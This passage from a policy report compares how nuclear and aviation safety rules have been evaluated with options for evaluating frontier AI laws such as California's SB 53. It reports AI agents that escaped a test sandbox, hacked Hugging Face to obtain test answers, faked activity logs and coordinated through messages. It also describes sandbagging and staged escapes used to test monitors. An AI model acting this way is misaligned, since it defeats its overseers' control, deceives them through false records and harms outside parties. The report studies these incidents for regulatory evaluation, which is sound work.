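estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two authorities have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. The method works only if the reviews are independent and all the flaws are about equally easy to find. If both authorities overlook the same kinds of flaw, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of remaining flaws will be too low. The method would be worth trying on a few safety-critical systems, but the authorities would lose some of the savings from relying on each other's work.

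### The door plug and Boeing oversight since 2024

In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills the space for an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to it were empty. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts holding the plug to make a repair and had not put them back. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

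This accident involved a different part of the regime. The FAA had approved a flawed design in MCAS, whereas the door plug was safe as designed but Boeing had assembled it wrongly. Downer thinks such a basic mistake supports accounts of a decline in Boeing's culture, though he warns against drawing large conclusions from a small sample. The warning is justified because Boeing builds hundreds of aircraft a year, and the rate of such errors is better evidence about its factories than the most famous error.

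The inspector general has also audited how the FAA oversees production of the 737 and 787. The audit found weaknesses that limit the agency's ability to identify and resolve Boeing's production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

Some of the corrections after the MAX crashes are still incomplete. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit of the certification. The FAA accepted all of them, but the OIG still lists two as open. One is to update the rule for new versions of old aircraft, which lets a manufacturer keep older standards for parts that a change does not affect. The international reviewers had found that the rule did not adequately address interactions among many separate changes. Such interactions were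 a large part of the problem with MCAS.

The FAA has begun to delegate more again. After the crashes, it stopped Boeing's employees from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and it later did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let them issue certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with the FAA.

This arrangement could provide much better evidence about delegation than the inquiries did. If an aircraft's quality is unrelated to the week in which it is ready, the two groups of aircraft should differ only in who inspected them. The FAA could compare the number of defects that airlines find in each group during the aircraft's first months of service. It would need to check that Boeing was not moving difficult aircraft into its own weeks. The comparison would apply to final inspections and not to the approval of designs, but it would include aircraft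 on which nothing went wrong.

### The parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima

The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident reported in 2012 and went further than the MAX investigations, concluding that oversight of the nuclear industry had effectively ceased. Suzuki's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* quotes its verdict that this was "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". Regulators and operators shared an interest in keeping reactors running and avoiding lawsuits, and they repeatedly weakened or postponed rules that threatened these aims. The power companies lobbied through their federation. The inquiry's examples included a diluted revision of the earthquake guidelines and improper discussions about rules for severe accidents.

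This is stronger evidence than an organisation chart or the IAEA's favourable 2007 review, because the inquiry traced particular decisions. It is less conclusive about what caused the accident, since Onagawa survived a similar wave under the same regulator, so capture did not make a disaster inevitable. Suzuki also notes that George Stigler, the economist who developed the theory of capture, gave the American NRC as an example. If both regulators were captured, capture does not explain why their plants fared so differently.

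A separate, privately organised inquiry put more weight on the "myth of absolute safety". It argued that the industry reassured the public that an accident could not happen, and that preparing for one then became taboo. This explanation overlaps with regulatory capture but predicts different evidence. A captured regulator knows about a danger and gives way to the industry, while one that believes the myth never takes the danger seriously. The regulator asked operators to write the justification for ignoring a total loss of power, which fits capture better.

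A Japanese court later cleared the operator's executives of criminal liability because it did not accept that they could have predicted such a huge tsunami. This ruling is compatible with the inquiry because a criminal court decides whether individuals are guilty, while a regulator can be at fault for failing to investigate a danger that nobody could yet predict with confidence.

Suzuki objects mainly to the new regulator that Japan created afterward. It was so determined to avoid capture that, in his view, it became isolated. He compares its strict rules to homework. Operators complete the tasks and assume they are safe, although the regulator may not have thought of the next hazard. Former NRC commissioner George Apostolakis told him the rules were "killing the industry". The new regulator's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, replied that all talks with operators should be public, because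 private ones would make people suspicious.

Much of Suzuki's evidence comes from interviews, including some with industry executives who have an interest in lighter rules. He also mentions press reports that members of the new regulator had settled a policy on volcanic ash in private before their public meeting. If true, the problem would be secrecy more than isolation. His objection still matters, because the inquiry could be right about the old regulator and still have recommended the wrong remedy. An evaluator could examine the new regulator's decisions to see how often operators have proposed safety improvements beyond the rules, how often the regulator has accepted them, and how many hazards it has found that the operators had missed.

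## How frontier AI differs from reactors and airliners

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) cites the two 737 MAX crashes as a warning about self-regulation. It points to a change in how the FAA delegates design checks. Manufacturers paid the engineers who did these checks, but the engineers used to report directly to the FAA. Under the newer system, a unit inside the company selects them and the company manages them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also uses the crashes to argue that auditors of AI developers must be independent.

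That advice may well be right, but the crash inquiries did not settle whether delegation was to blame. Much of the research on AI governance borrows lessons from the two industries in this way, without assessing how strong the evidence for them was.

### What AI researchers have borrowed

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear precedent to draw lessons for AI. They cover four areas:

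- the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it
- international security and rivalry between states
- international institutions and agreements, including proposals for an AI version of the IAEA
- domestic safety regulation

Only the work on domestic regulation is mainly about keeping nuclear plants safe, and Hatz describes it as relatively new. It recommends, for example, that AI developers show that certain risks stay below a set threshold and decide in advance which events to report, and that a single outside body oversee the developers. Hatz finds this work "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

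Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software, that private companies lead its development and that it changes very fast. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which approaches failed and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is a good defence of the analogy for those purposes, but a safety rule is worth copying only if it worked at reactors for reasons that also apply to AI. Hatz notes that some of the reviewed works acknowledge part of this problem, namely that nuclear technology is a single case and there is no counterfactual history to compare it with.

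In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied industry consortia in aviation and nuclear power. They drew four lessons from each industry for two AI bodies, the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. They used incident statistics and case histories as well as regulatory documents, so they looked at results more than most of this literature does. They concluded that consortia were "key to improving safety outcomes" in both industries. The evidence is weaker than this wording suggests, because other changes were improving safety in both at the same time.

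INPO's success probably also depended on full membership and a regulator that could shut down bad plants, conditions that AI may not meet. Full membership is no longer certain even in the nuclear industry, where several reactor start-ups are balking at joining, according to Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing models in use and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Some safeguards depend on a developer's statement about its own system, and that means little unless a trusted outsider can verify it.

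Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit AI developers. Most of the regimes were American, and they included aircraft certification and cyber security at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm was severe and uncertain, checks were costly, information was sensitive and the market had few firms. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, while private auditors handle most governance and security audits under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

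Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits were effective. They assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. This assumption is reasonable, but their cases show only what governments do. The FAA was heavily involved in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, which still had two fatal crashes.

### The case against an FDA for AI

Approval regulation requires a firm to test a product and lets the regulator block its release if the results are poor. Aircraft certification is one example, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the US Food and Drug Administration's control of new medicines as their model. They argue that approval works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product (usually a molecule), knows which firms are developing it, and can see that the tests took place. The regulator also knows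 what harm to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate the risk.

Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly:

- Customers can modify a model after approval, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product.
- Some possible harms may be ones that nobody has thought of.
- A developer might train a model without telling the regulator.
- Thieves could copy a model that never received approval, whereas an abandoned drug usually stays on the shelf.

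Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for frontier AI. They do not think these obstacles are permanent, and point out that drug approval took most of a century to develop. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls approval regulation particularly promising, but it also sees problems with enforcement. It warns that a firm could secretly use an unapproved model internally or release a different model from the one regulators approved.

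Even for medicines, approval does not guarantee that good evidence will follow. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

### Which rules to copy, and whether they worked

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched all US federal agencies for possible models for AI regulation. They scored agencies on how many restrictions their rules contain, how many staff have doctorates, how heavily they fine large companies, and how often their rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. The NRC and the FAA both scored in the top 5 percent overall, although the NRC was only at the 48th percentile for fines. None of the scores measured whether an agency had reduced harm. This is not a flaw in the method, because the search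 was meant only to suggest case studies, but it means that a high score does not show that an agency's rules worked.

Other works start from the success of the two industries. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for the features of risk management that made nuclear energy and aviation "so safe". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) states that regulation contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Flying has become far safer, but engines, navigation and weather forecasts improved too, and "contributed" doesn't specify how much of the gain came from regulation.

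Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is one of the few to ask when a private regime reduces harm. Trout compares how careful companies are when insured with how careful they would be otherwise. Insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays (moral hazard), or more careful if the insurer inspects them and charges more for bad practice. To judge which effect is likely to be larger, Trout examines cases where insurers succeeded and cases where they failed. Trout concludes that a specialised AI insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, could reduce catastrophic risk, but only if the government designs a mandate carefully. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

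The history of nuclear rules is another reason to be cautious about copying them. Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states adopted the measures against the spread of nuclear weapons that they found acceptable, which were not necessarily the most reliable. A domestic safety rule can also survive for decades because companies and politicians tolerate it, so its age is weak evidence that it works.

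### Features that affect evaluation

Whether a method of evaluation can move from reactors or airliners to AI depends on the features in this table.

| Feature | Reactors and airliners | Frontier AI: harder to evaluate | Frontier AI: easier to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | One reactor operator in France, more than 25 in the US; two main makers of large airliners | About as few leading developers | More than a billion users |
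| Stability of design | Decades | New models replace old ones quickly | Copies of one version are identical |
| Service experience | Little for reactors, vast for airliners | Short for each version | Heavy daily use, and tests are quick to repeat |
| Agreement on what an accident is | Clear for crashes, disputed for core melts | No settled list | Regulators can still fix definitions before a disaster |
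| Location of harm | Starts at a known plant or aircraft | Can appear far from the developer | Usage logs may help trace it |
| Deliberate harm | Mostly a separate security problem | Central to the risk | Testers can imitate attackers |
| Models of failure | Detailed, though incomplete | Weak for the model's own behaviour | Testers can measure some steps directly |
| Regulator's view inside | Inspectors on site, but dependent on company records | Largely up to the developer | Investigators can rerun saved models |

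### Few developers and many users

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that international oversight could focus on five to ten companies. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Either number is too small for a convincing comparison between regulated and unregulated firms. Developers also offer much the same models in many countries, so a strict rule in one country may change what users get elsewhere, as it does with aircraft.

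Frontier AI's billion users provide far more data than reactors or airliners do, but mainly about ordinary use. If a billion people each made one request a day and a model gave dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 requests, there would be 10,000 cases a day, and someone would soon notice. Very few users try to build a biological weapon, so even a year of ordinary use would reveal little about whether the model would help them.

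### Short-lived designs and exact copies

Downer's explanation for why airliners are safe depends on designs that change slowly and fly for decades, but AI models change quickly and have short service lives. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier only if its performance is within a year of the best, whereas a reactor can run for 40 years. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. The relationship between a model's size and its ability also changes over time. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a late-2023 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

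Copies of a single version of an AI model are much more alike than reactors or aircraft are. Boeing's workers left the bolts out of one aircraft's door plug, but a developer can't make the same kind of mistake with one copy of a model. A test of one copy therefore applies to all copies with the same settings and surrounding software. But the copies also share every hidden fault, as reactors in a standard series may.

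Testers can also repeat a trial thousands of times in a day. By the rule of three, 300,000 trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a result that might take years to reach with physical equipment. But the trials need to be independent. Suppose the testers wrote 1,000 different scenarios and ran each one 300 times. If failure depends almost entirely on the scenario, they have in effect only 1,000 trials:

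3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003, or about 1 in 330

Even that limit applies only to scenarios like the ones tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a model might conceal dangerous abilities during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. Pumps and valves do not have this problem. If a model sandbags, running more of the same tests would make the result more precise without making it more accurate.

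### Defining and locating accidents

Researchers who counted core melts disagreed about a handful of cases, but for AI there is no settled list of the kinds of event to count. The total would be very different depending on whether developers counted stolen models, cyberattacks that used their systems, or dangerous answers that a filter blocked.

Frontier AI also differs in how developers judge whether a risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most mature industries compare the risk that remains after safeguards with a stable baseline. Many AI organisations instead use marginal risk, the amount a model adds compared with a baseline they choose, and their baselines vary. This can hide a large increase in total risk. If each new model may add up to 10 percent to the risk from models already available, then after ten releases the risk could be 1.1¹⁰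 ≈ 2.6 times its original level without any developer having exceeded the limit.

Harm from AI can also be hard to trace to its source. The source of the Fukushima accident was clear, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attackers used AI, or whose. The developer's logs may contain the evidence if the attackers used its own service, but it may have no record if they used a stolen or openly released model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that some harms could be global or irreversible, which would leave little chance to learn from a first accident as aviation has done.

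### People who cause harm on purpose

Accident rates for reactors and airliners mostly describe failures that nobody intended. A pump that fails once in 100,000 starts does not fail more often because someone has noticed. An AI safeguard with the same failure rate is much less reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. With 300,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

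1 − e^(−300,000 ÷ 100,000) = 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95 percent

An attacker who succeeds can reuse the method and share it with others. Attackers also adapt to new defences, so last year's rate of successful attacks may be a poor predictor of next year's. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in cyber security, where victims also often keep attacks secret.

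Evaluators have one advantage in that they can hire people to attack a model under controlled conditions instead of waiting for a real attack. Companies already test their computer networks this way. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the testers had less time or skill than a real attacker would.

### Models of failure

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilistic safety analysis, such as PRA, with deterministic analysis, in which engineers assume that a particular failure has happened and check whether the system survives. A reactor must withstand a major pipe break even if the worst single fault in its safety systems occurs at the same time, and an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. The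 US Navy goes further and does not use probability estimates to certify its submarines, because nobody can verify the estimates.

Engineers can do deterministic analysis of reactors and airliners because they designed each part and know the physical laws that govern it. Developers train an AI model instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so they have no complete description of how it works internally. They can test how it behaves in particular situations, but they can't derive from its design how it will behave in all others.

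Probabilities are also difficult. Touzet and colleagues cite a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues for the misuse of an AI model:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(the misuse causes harm)

The second and third probabilities are conditional on the steps before them. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the result is 1 in 1,000. Developers' tests mostly concern the first value, the probability that the capability exists. Proving that it exists would only double the estimate, but each of the other two values could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Analysts usually have to ask experts for those two values, whereas they can check part of a nuclear plant's probabilistic risk assessment against plants' operating records.

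### What regulators can see

AI developers control much more of what outsiders see than reactor operators do. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit to make clear how much an auditor has checked. The lowest level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

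Training a frontier model is hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a data centre that would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. A regulator could detect such a site from outside, but would still need the developer's cooperation to learn what it was training there and how staff were using the resulting model.

With the developer's cooperation, investigators could sometimes learn more from an AI failure than they can from a wrecked reactor or aircraft. They could rerun an exact copy of the model, changing one circumstance at a time to see when the failure disappears, if the developer has kept that version and a record of what it was asked to do.

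## Which evaluation methods could be used on frontier AI rules

Investigators can rerun a failed AI model only if its developer has kept the right records and gives them access. Most other ways of evaluating AI rules also depend on developers' records, and new laws have begun to require some of these records. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. The European Union also regulates general-purpose AI models, and its code of practice sets out how developers can comply.

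### What the laws produce as data

| Rules | Data that developers must provide | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | Frameworks, but no incident statistics |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Not yet in force |
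| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Incident reports, independent audits every year from 2028 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Reports of serious incidents | Apparently no incident statistics |

Under SB 53, a developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An incident report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack.

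The reports are confidential, but the office will publish anonymised annual summaries, according to the National Law Review. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed by August 2026.

The first summary may contain very few incidents, because the law's definition is narrow. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI may not have had to report this. The three state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", and three of the definition's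 four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A state official told California legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But it was reportable under the EU AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Incident counts for 2026 would therefore differ between California and Europe even if both authorities knew the same facts.

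Most of the public evidence has come from outside the reporting system. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. California has since sued the company, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if the January summary lists no critical incidents, there could still have been dozens of such cases.

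California may widen the definition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to it (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The November recommendations, which are not yet law, include broader incident reporting and safety standards set by the state (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

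### Which methods could work

| Method | Verdict for AI rules | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Accident counts | Useless for disasters, possible for lesser incidents | A common definition and a measure of exposure |
| Risk models | Good for single safeguards, poor for total risk | Measured failure rates for each step |
| Precursor scoring | Promising, starting with a simple severity scale | Detailed reports of incidents that harmed nobody |
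| Before-and-after studies | Weak for a whole law, strong for a safeguard introduced at random | Records from before the change |
| Inspection data | Useful for checking compliance | Common standards, and auditors whose work overlaps |
| Case comparison | Poor for ranking laws | Authorities that can share confidential reports |
| Peer review | Useful for checking regulators' judgement | Reviewers who choose the files they see |
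| Accident inquiry | The most useful method now | An investigator with legal powers, and saved models |

### Counts and risk models

SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Counting such disasters will not show whether the law works. If all twelve companies with published frontier safety policies went a year without a disaster, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 3 ÷ 12, or one disaster per developer every four years, which nobody would consider safe.

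Losses of control in testing are common enough to count, but an evaluator also needs to know how much testing took place. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in a thousand test runs but might reflect good containment in ten million. Evaluators could measure exposure in test runs, or in hours that agents spend working with access to tools, instead of in reactor-years. SB 53 does not require reports to include any such figure.

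Regulators should publish both the number of incidents per agent and the total. If a developer runs ten times as many agents and has three times as many incidents, its rate per agent has fallen by 70 percent, but outsiders face three times as many incidents. Analysts must also agree on what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or 700, much as Fukushima could be counted as one core-melt accident or three.

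Probabilistic risk assessment is hard to adapt to AI because developers' tests cover little beyond the probability that a dangerous capability exists, which is the first term in the 2025 formula from Wisakanto and colleagues. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) pointed out that many developers also choose their own baselines. A comparison of two developers' total risk estimates would therefore mainly reflect their assumptions.

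The same kind of model is much more useful for one safeguard at a time. OpenAI itself asked California in August to require monitoring of models during training and testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports. The expected number of harmful escapes under such a rule could be written as:

harmful escapes = test runs × P(escape) × P(monitoring misses it) × P(it causes harm)

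The rule would act mainly on the third term, which a regulator can measure. Testers could stage escapes without telling the monitoring team when, and record how many the team caught and how quickly. If the team missed 30 of 100 staged escapes before the rule and 10 of 100 afterwards, harmful escapes should fall by about two-thirds, provided the other terms stay the same.

Real escapes may be harder to catch than staged ones. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so a staged escape that left accurate logs would make monitoring look better than it was. Testers would therefore have to include evidence tampering in their attacks and update the attacks as incidents revealed new methods. The result would still be an estimate for one safeguard, not the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on steps that nobody has measured.

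### Scoring near misses

The NRC's precursor scores depend on known failure rates for the equipment that still worked. At OpenAI, both the isolation of the test environment and the monitoring failed. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the complaint. The harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for test answers rather than, for example, a hospital's control systems. Nobody knows the chance that the next group of agents will have an equally harmless aim, so a score such as "1 in 10,000" would be falsely precise.

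A regulator could start with a cruder scale based on facts that investigators can establish: whether the agents got outside the developer's systems, whether they broke into someone else's, whether the developer discovered the incident itself, and how long the incident lasted. The attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, would score badly on all four. Two analysts should score each case separately so the regulator learns how often they disagree.

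Researchers could later estimate some of the missing probabilities by experiment. If OpenAI has kept the models and their instructions, researchers could rerun the test many times in a sealed copy of the network, with more damaging targets within reach, and record how often the agents attack them. Nobody can repeat a near miss at a real nuclear plant hundreds of times.

Both steps need more detail than the state laws require. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a short summary would not answer, including how hard the environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how their safeguards differed from those of public models. They propose that developers report anything unexpected that reveals a security failure or advanced abilities in areas such as cyberattacks or biology, even if it did no harm.

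A broad definition of reportable incidents could bring the regulator many trivial reports, and the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But the regulator would not have to investigate every report. The NRC's reviewers screen out most reports at the first stage, and they find the serious cases because operators do not make that selection for them. Arnold and Llerena would also let developers report less urgent incidents periodically and in anonymised or combined form, which would reduce the work involved. Combined reports could be used to track totals but not to score individual cases.

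### Telling more reports from more incidents

If California widens its definition of a reportable incident, developers will probably report more incidents, and critics may conclude that AI has become more dangerous or that the law has failed. An evaluator can test these conclusions against a second list of incidents that does not come from the developers.

In an example with invented numbers, developers report 10 incidents in the year before a law takes effect and 30 in the year after. Each year, auditors search a sample of the developers' logs without seeing the reports and find 10 incidents. Developers had reported 4 of the 10 found in the first year and 8 of the 10 found in the second.

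| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by developers | 10 | 30 |
| Incidents found by auditors | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents on both lists | 4 | 8 |
| Share of auditors' incidents that developers had reported | 40% | 80% |
| Estimated total | 10 × 10 ÷ 4 = 25 | 30 × 10 ÷ 8 = 37.5 |

The estimates use the same overlap calculation as the example of flaws in an aircraft design. Reports tripled after the law, but the estimated number of incidents rose by only half, so most of the increase in reports came from a larger share of incidents being reported.

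The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, so that auditors are as likely to find an incident that the developer reported as one it did not. In practice, conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists. Suppose auditors in both years are twice as likely to find a reported incident as an unreported one. Before the law they found 4 of the 10 reported incidents, or 40 percent, so they would have found only 20 percent of the rest. The 6 unreported incidents on their list then imply 30 in total. After the law, the same reasoning gives 15 unreported incidents:

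before: 10 + 6 ÷ 0.2 = 40

after: 30 + 2 ÷ 0.133 = 45

The rise shrinks from 50 percent to about 12 percent, although the auditors' bias was the same in both years. If a developer steered auditors towards systems where it had found nothing to report, the lists would overlap too little and the estimated total would be too high rather than too low. An incident in which agents erased every trace would appear on neither list, so no version of the calculation would include it.

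Small numbers also make these estimates unreliable. If 3 incidents had appeared on both lists before the law and 9 afterwards, both estimates would be about 33, with no rise. A real study would need auditors to find far more than 10 incidents a year.

Illinois's annual audits could supply the second list of incidents from 2028, but only if auditors search for incidents as well as check paperwork. They would have to choose which logs to search, use the same definition of an incident as the developers, and finish searching before seeing any incident reports.

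### Comparing before and after

The two-list method also needs a year of data from before the law took effect. For SB 53 that means 2025, so an auditor would have to search old logs, if developers kept them. New York and Illinois still have a few weeks before their laws take effect, but 2026 is a poor baseline for them because the same companies already had to comply with SB 53. The most useful thing a legislature could do now is require developers to preserve the logs of serious test failures before it changes the rules again.

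Even with good records, it would be hard to tell from a simple before-and-after comparison whether any of these laws worked. The attack on Hugging Face prompted calls for slower development, lawsuits and new safeguards within a few months. If incidents fall in 2027, the cause could be the law, the shock of the attack, the fear of being sued or better models. Researchers who studied American reactors after Three Mile Island had the same difficulty. There is also no good comparison group, since developers below the $500 million threshold are smaller and do different work.

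Single safeguards are easier to test, because one developer may carry out thousands of test runs. A regulator could require a developer to add a new form of monitoring to its test environments in random order, and then compare incident rates between the environments that already have it and those still waiting. No environment would have less protection than it has today. If the two groups had equal amounts of testing, detecting a doubling in the incident rate would take about 68 incidents in total. OpenAI has admitted to more losses of control than that, although several may share one cause, which would make them less informative.

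The regulator should assign whole environments, not individual agents, to the old or new monitoring. At OpenAI, agents left messages for one another, and about 1,200 found the message board. If agents in the same environment were split between the two groups, those under the old monitoring could affect those under the new monitoring, which would make the comparison less reliable.

### Audits, other jurisdictions and peer review

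SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but according to the Assembly's analysis, it sets no particular standards for what they disclose. A developer that promises less is therefore more likely to be found compliant. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If so, OpenAI broke a commitment that a less ambitious company would not have made. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

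Audit findings would become more useful if California set minimum standards, as the November recommendations propose. The state has also created a system for approving independent organisations that verify AI safety, and the governor's order requires it to publish the criteria for them by 1 May 2027. Those criteria could require every auditor to work at several developers, and two auditors to sometimes examine the same developer. Without such overlap, it would be hard to tell whether a long list of violations came from a bad developer or a strict auditor, a problem that also arises when comparing the NRC's regions. Even with overlap, the number of violations would measure compliance, and its link to catastrophic risk would still be an assumption.

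Comparing the three state laws wouldn't show which works best, because they share a definition and apply to largely the same companies. California and the EU offer a better contrast, because their rules classified the attack on Hugging Face differently. For several incidents that affected both places, an evaluator could compare when each authority learned of them, what details it received and what it made the developer change. This would show which rules produce more information, but not which make AI safer.

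Such a study would require authorities to share confidential reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU AI Act lets authorities share them with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, but that some state laws restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of internal use. There are so few developers that researchers could probably identify them even with their names removed, so the agreements would have to rely on penalties for leaks.

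Peer review has a similar role. Experts from the UK AI Security Institute or the European AI Office could visit California's regulator, as nuclear regulators visit one another. A two-week visit based on interviews could be as misleading as the one to Japan in 2007. A better method would be to give several authorities the same 20 incident files and ask each separately which incidents were reportable, how serious they were and what should happen next. The NRC found real differences between its regions with a similar exercise. The reviewers should draw the files at random from everything the regulator received, including reports it dismissed.

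### Investigating one incident thoroughly

An inquiry can produce evidence from a single incident. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, have already investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They reported in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from their work.

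OpenAI set the terms of the investigators' access. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and corrected the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's safety system, or SB 53, was at fault. The 737 MAX inquiries were informative about regulation largely because investigators could see what managers and officials had known before the crashes.

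California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but alleges that OpenAI answered them with a "smattering" of public information and redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute this. Still, a company facing penalties has a reason to tell its opponent as little as it can. In aviation, a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates the causes of crashes, while courts and the FAA deal with blame and punishment.

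An AI investigator would need similar independence, the right to question staff, and access to the saved models and logs for any period it chose. It should also examine a random sample of incidents that caused no harm. If the same weakness appeared in most of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control but rarely in test runs that stayed contained, that would be far better evidence about its importance than one famous case. This method would yield more in its first year than any other on this list.

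### Continuous supervision

Most of these methods need records that a developer has little reason to keep for outsiders. One way to get them is to assign a permanent team of supervisors to each developer, with the right to see almost any document, attend meetings and ask questions at any time. The NRC has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and bank regulators go further. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. California's governor has asked for advice on a version for AI, in which independent verification organisations would work inside developers' offices.

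Continuous supervision would suit AI partly because the most dangerous events may happen before a model's release, when developers test their strongest systems with some safeguards turned off. Supervisors at OpenAI in May 2026 might have asked about the irregular activity there two months before the attack. Developers can also prepare for an annual audit or write a report that only technically complies with the law, but they can't predict every question from supervisors who know the company well.

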